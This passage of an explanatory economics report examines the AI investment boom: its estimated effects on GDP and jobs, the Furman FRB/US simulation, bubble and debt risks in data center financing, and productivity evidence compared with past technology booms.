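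Federal Reserve economists who reviewed the wider evidence, mostly in the first half of 2026, concluded that AI's effects on the labor market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Irwin's argument that booming stocks and weak hiring can coexist has held up well, but there is much less support for the idea that AI is the main reason hiring is weak.

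### Putting both effects in one model

The wealth effect and data center construction are happening at the same time, and both can push up interest rates, which reduces other spending. Adding their separate effects together therefore overstates the total. In November 2026, Furman tried to account for this with FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996.

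Furman estimated how far investment in computers, communications equipment and data center buildings had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of the excess was spent on imports, which add nothing to GDP, leaving about 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending. He then ran the model with and without this extra investment, and separately added the rise in stock prices.

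| By the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildout alone | About 0.3% higher | About 0.1 point lower |
| Buildout and stock gains together | About 0.6% higher | About 0.3 point lower |

These are differences in the size of the economy after more than two years, so they are not comparable with annual growth rates. In the Federal Reserve staff figures, the quarterly contributions from the start of 2025 to early 2026 add up to about 0.7% of GDP after subtracting imports. Furman's 0.3% for the buildout is smaller partly because he leaves out software, counts only spending above the earlier trend, and assumes a higher import share.

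Interest rates matter because the boom arrived when the Fed already considered the economy to be at full employment and inflation was above its target. In the simulation, the Fed gradually raises rates in response to stronger demand and inflation, which discourages home building and other investment that depends on borrowing. Higher rates also affect who benefits, since a family with no stocks that wants to buy a home gets little from the wealth effect but pays more for a mortgage.

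Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommended Furman's analysis to readers who want a "more general equilibrium view", one that accounts for how different parts of the economy affect each other. Bivens agrees with Furman that the stock market has mattered more than the buildout, but his estimate of the total is much higher. In the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, he estimates that the two together add more than a percentage point to GDP growth. His earlier briefing notes got close to 1 point only by rounding both effects up "aggressively", and they don't calculate how much of the gain higher interest rates would offset. This makes Furman's lower estimate more convincing, though it depends on one model and an uncertain import share. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) describes a separate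 University of Hawaiʻi analysis, which also found that the US would have grown more slowly without the boom but would not have been in recession.

Furman's simulation covers only AI's effects on demand and leaves out any increase in what the economy can produce, whether from workers using AI or from the new data centers. People in the model form their expectations from past economic data, so they can't spend or invest more in anticipation of what AI might do. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs debatable, and Carollo and colleagues also judge the effect to be small so far. If it grows, the economy could expand faster without adding to inflation, and the Fed would have less reason to raise rates.

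## Is it a bubble, or will the investment pay off?

### What Irwin has said

None of the articles confirmed to be by Irwin predicts a crash. In his September 2025 Axios article on stocks and jobs, he wrote that the boom could raise productivity if AI does what its enthusiasts expect, and he saw the danger in the job market rather than in share prices. An article that the Benton Institute lists under his name is more hopeful. Business leaders had told him that AI-driven productivity gains were the world's best hope of limiting the pain as working-age people become scarcer.

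Axios Macro came closer to the bubble question on November 19, in an item published online as Axios' *What to expect if this economic cycle mirrors 2001* (2025). The item, which has no confirmed byline, noted that 2000 also had a stock market led by a few fashionable companies, solid growth and weakening job creation. It used the earlier cycle to consider what might happen next, but did not predict a repeat.

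Irwin's colleagues have been blunter. In the June 2026 Axios article "Revenge of the AI bubble", Zachary Basu suggested that the real bubble may have been the belief that companies could use AI everywhere and count on it to pay for itself.

### Spending ahead of revenue

The argument for a bust starts with the cost of the buildout. Van Nieuwerburgh now projects that it will reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. A March 2026 draft by Van Nieuwerburgh, which arrived at $8.2 trillion, shows how such a total is calculated. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion ($5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power), and developers' plans could add as much as 200 gigawatts of US capacity, equal to a thousand of these campuses. The total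 therefore assumes that developers build everything they have planned. The country has only about 50 gigawatts today, and shortages of electricity or chips could hold some of the projects back.

The largest companies' capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion. They estimate that five of the companies will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027, although none has given formal guidance for that year.

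Wachter and Wachter then infer the companies' expectations from their spending. If a company invests until the last dollar just breaks even, a surge in investment implies that it expects its equipment to become much more productive. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and with further jumps in productivity the total could reach 58 percentage points. But the model assumes that the companies have judged the payoff correctly, and people who see a bubble dispute that.

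Chips make the target harder to hit because they don't last long. The model uses a standard rule for what equipment must earn each year, after running costs, to be worth buying:

yearly earnings per dollar of equipment = required return + depreciation rate

Suppose investors require a 10% annual return. Railroad track that lasts 40 years loses 2.5% of its original value each year, so it must earn 12.5 cents a year per dollar invested. A chip that lasts five years must earn 30 cents, and one that lasts three years must earn 43 cents. The $5.6 billion of equipment on a single campus would therefore have to earn $1.7 billion a year if it lasts five years, or $2.4 billion if it lasts three.

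In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, because newer chips overtake them and constant use wears them out. Their actual useful life depends partly on demand, because customers will still pay for old chips as long as computing power is scarce.

### Is the demand real?

So far, demand looks strong. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve report that AI companies' revenues have grown extremely fast, and that data centers need more memory chips than manufacturers can make, which has pushed up prices. Most businesses still use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves plenty of room for growth. Demand for AI was still rising when chip stocks slumped in June 2026, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026). Microsoft reduced its planned spending in the fall,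 but this is poor evidence of a glut because its suppliers were running late.

It is harder to tell whether customers will keep paying enough to cover the cost. Basu reported in his June Axios article that Uber had capped employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of AI use because employees were running throwaway tasks to climb it, so some of the measured demand was worthless. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found savings well below projections, though most of the companies planned to spend more. They won't keep raising their budgets forever if the savings don't arrive. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the question of whether AI spending will show up in revenue "the most fair criticism".

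Some of the demand also comes from inside the industry. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers rely on a small number of AI developers as customers, and that investments and contracts tie chip designers, cloud companies and developers together. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The deal guaranteed a market for computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Such deals help young companies borrow, but they also mean a drop in outside demand would hit several companies at once.

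### Where the debt is

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a company can take on large obligations without reporting them as debt. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a deal in which Meta sold 80% of the roughly $30 billion project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the cost.

Meta will be the only tenant, with five successive four-year leases starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the property then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta is certain to be liable for either future rent or the guarantee, yet accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now.

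The guarantee protects the lenders, so they depend more on Meta's finances than on the value of an empty data center. Meta carries more risk than its accounts show. It also pays more to borrow this way, because the venture's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta can keep looking like a software company, which investors value more highly than a company that owns a lot of infrastructure.

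Hyperion is one of many such deals. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. A broader count by The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the website Arpu, found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies, roughly triple what they owed on existing leases and long-term borrowing. Much of this is the future cost of capacity that the companies may well need, but they have promised to pay for it even if they no longer want it.

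Lenders have less protection when the borrower is a young AI developer and the collateral is chips. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, Chicago Booth reports. If the lease payments stop, the company sells the chips. An AI developer is most likely to miss payments when demand for AI has fallen, which is also when used chips would fetch the least.

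Some signs are reassuring. PREA Quarterly (2026), a real estate investment magazine, reports that fewer data center loans are now at risk of coming due at the same time, because developers have turned to selling bonds. Most of the bonds in a recent wave of borrowing run for more than five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a forum for central banks. But the BIS also found that the price of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had risen, especially for those with weaker credit ratings.

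### Could a bust spread?

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks the stock market looks like a bubble but doubts that AI's financing threatens a wider crisis. Internet companies in the 1990s raised money mainly by selling shares, so when they failed, the losses fell mostly on their shareholders. Before 2008, home buyers and banks had borrowed heavily against houses, so when prices fell, one unpaid debt led to another. Bivens compared the AI boom with both busts and found that it resembled neither, because companies as a whole were still paying for their investment mostly out of profits.

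That finding relied on data up to the end of 2025 and quickly became outdated. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers will need $2.9 trillion for extra computing between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. Bivens also acknowledged that financiers are good at hiding risk from the kind of economy-wide data he used. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) called for stronger oversight of AI's increasingly opaque financing before it puts the wider economy at greater risk.

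Still, more borrowing doesn't make another crisis like 2008 likely. The biggest borrowers have very profitable businesses outside AI, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to conclude that data center debt endangers the whole financial system. Bivens's conclusion is still plausible, but his evidence for it is weaker than it was.

A bust could do serious harm without a banking crisis. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) explains how the BIS thinks a bust might unfold. If investors begin to doubt AI's payoff, hyperscalers could cut their spending. Engineering firms and data center developers that borrowed to expand would then struggle to repay, and their lenders would take losses. Investors in some private credit funds that lend to AI companies are already asking for their money back. Falling share prices would also make households poorer, so consumption would weaken along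 with investment.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. In February 2026, Goldman Sachs calculated that a 10% fall in stocks lasting through the second quarter would cut that year's GDP growth by about 0.5 percentage point, Fortune (2026) reported. Bivens considers a larger fall of about 25%, which would erase roughly $10 trillion of household wealth. If households spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would drop by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks an otherwise healthy economy could probably survive that without a recession.

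A gloomier analysis by The Economist, reprinted in The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, estimates that a crash like the dot-com bust would cut consumer spending by 1.6% of GDP and cause a recession. Much of the gap between this estimate and Bivens's could come from the assumed spending rate. At 5 cents per dollar of lost wealth, the highest of the published rates, Bivens's $10 trillion loss would also reduce spending by about 1.6% of GDP.

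The Economist expects the loss of AI investment to do much less damage than the fall in consumption, because so much of that investment goes on chips imported from Taiwan.

The last technology bust took time to reach the economy. Stocks peaked in early 2000, but business investment didn't peak until the end of that year, according to Econbrowser's July 2026 post *Imagine*. The think tank CEPR compares the growth that followed with official forecasts from January 2001. The US economy grew by 1.0%, 1.7% and 2.8% over the next three years, against forecasts of 2.4%, 3.4% and 3.3%. The shortfall totaled 3.6 percentage points, though the September 11 attacks also contributed.

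Econbrowser published its post when an index of seven large technology companies had fallen 12% from its May peak. The hyperscalers raised their combined spending plans that autumn, so the drop didn't start a bust. It shows that share prices can fall a long way while companies keep building.

### Has AI made the economy more productive?

AI could turn out to be both a bubble and a major advance. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" and also a likely boost to productivity, perhaps a transformational one. Paul Krugman was unsure whether it was a bubble.

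In its February 2026 article on company spending plans, Axios made the optimistic case that the investment and the returns companies seek from it imply a significant boost to productivity. It argued that this boost was already visible in 2025, when GDP grew well despite weak hiring. Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was counting on such gains to justify lower interest rates.

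Solid growth with little hiring means that labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is rising, but it doesn't show why. In July 2026, Axios reported an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, that found a cause other than AI. Output per hour had risen 2.5% in a year, compared with an average of 1.6% over the previous two decades. Over ten years, the faster rate would raise output per hour by 28% instead of 17%. But total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labor and capital combined, had barely changed.

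The two measures can diverge because workers produce more when they have more equipment to work with, even if nobody has found a better way of doing anything:

growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital used per hour

If capital's share is one-third, a 6% rise in the capital used per hour adds 2% to output per hour, with no change in total factor productivity. Companies can use more capital per hour by buying more equipment or by making fuller use of what they have. Tedeschi finds that they have mostly made fuller use of what they have, for example by running factories for longer and filling more hotel rooms. A hotel that fills more rooms with the same staff produces more per hour of work, but it can't make further gains this way once every room is full.

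The result depends on counting only the capital in use. If the estimate counted every hotel room, occupied or empty, a fuller hotel would show up as a gain in total factor productivity.

Tedeschi also found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but that their lead began before the pandemic, when today's AI tools didn't exist. This weakens the claim that the 2025 figures already showed AI's benefits. But another of his examples supports the optimists. Companies were making fuller use of server racks and AI chips they had already bought, which is evidence against a glut.

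Carollo and colleagues likewise trace most of the recent productivity improvement to causes that predate generative AI. But they think large and persistent gains are likely, because AI is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to further inventions. AI also appears to be speeding up research, and their examples include the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

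How long the gains last matters as much as how large they are. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Once everyone has light bulbs, output per hour stays higher but no longer grows faster than it did before. AI's effect on growth could fade in the same way if it mainly helps people do existing tasks more quickly, but it could last much longer if AI keeps producing new discoveries.

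Even a lasting gain might not recreate the late 1990s, when productivity surged, inflation stayed low and displaced workers quickly found new jobs. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) points out that baby boomers were then in their prime working years and expanding trade was making imports cheaper. Now the boomers are retiring, immigration is down and tariffs are raising prices. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller warned that a new technology's disruptions come first and "the benefits take time."

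Bivens notes that AI could greatly raise productivity without making much money for the companies that build it, which would be great for most people but terrible for anyone who bought their shares at today's prices.

### Railroads, fiber and chips

Investors in earlier technology booms often had that experience. The Nasdaq stock index fell 76% after the dot-com peak, and more than half of all publicly traded internet companies went bankrupt or disappeared, according to Duke University. But the fiber-optic cables laid during the boom made internet access much cheaper. *Seeing Double*, a Richmond Fed article (O'Trakoun, 2025), concludes that telecom companies built far too much in the short run, but demand eventually caught up.

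O'Trakoun also found that investment in information processing equipment and software had followed a path similar to that of telecom equipment investment in the 1990s. But investment in data center buildings nearly tripled between late 2022 and mid-2025, after adjusting for inflation, while investment in telecom buildings barely rose over the equivalent part of the earlier boom.

The table compares four investment booms, using Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of their size, the updated Brookings figure for AI, and Kshirsagar's account of how long the assets lasted.

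| Boom | Average share of US GDP a year | Life of the main assets |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Track: 40 years or more |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Power plants and lines: 40–50 years |
| Telecom, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Fiber: much of it still in use |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | Chips: 1–3 years |

AI's share is the largest, but most of it pays for equipment that will wear out or become outdated within a few years. On Van Nieuwerburgh's sample campus, the building and power supply make up about a third of the cost. If the same proportion applies to the whole buildout, spending on the longer-lived parts would average about 1.2% of GDP a year, half the railroads' share. Even these parts may become outdated, because new chips need more power and different cooling, and refitting an old data center can be expensive.

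Kshirsagar doubts that an AI bust would leave the public much to use. A bankrupt railroad's track could carry grain for decades, but a startup that bought two-year-old chips from a failed data center would be competing against companies with much better ones. A power connection or a building shell would still be worth having.

Kshirsagar also questions whether the public would gain as much from a successful AI boom as it did from the railroads. Railroads charged for freight by weight and distance, and regulators eventually limited their rates, so farmers kept most of the benefit of reaching distant markets. Hyperscalers face no comparable limits on AI prices. They can see which of their customers' products are succeeding, and they sell competing software. The investment is therefore more likely to pay off for its owners, with less chance that everyone else will get the gains cheaply.

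Competition could prevent this. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so others can run the models on their own hardware. The weights don't wear out, and people could still use them if the company that made them went bankrupt. Carollo and colleagues report that such models are improving quickly, although fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI had adopted them by March 2026.
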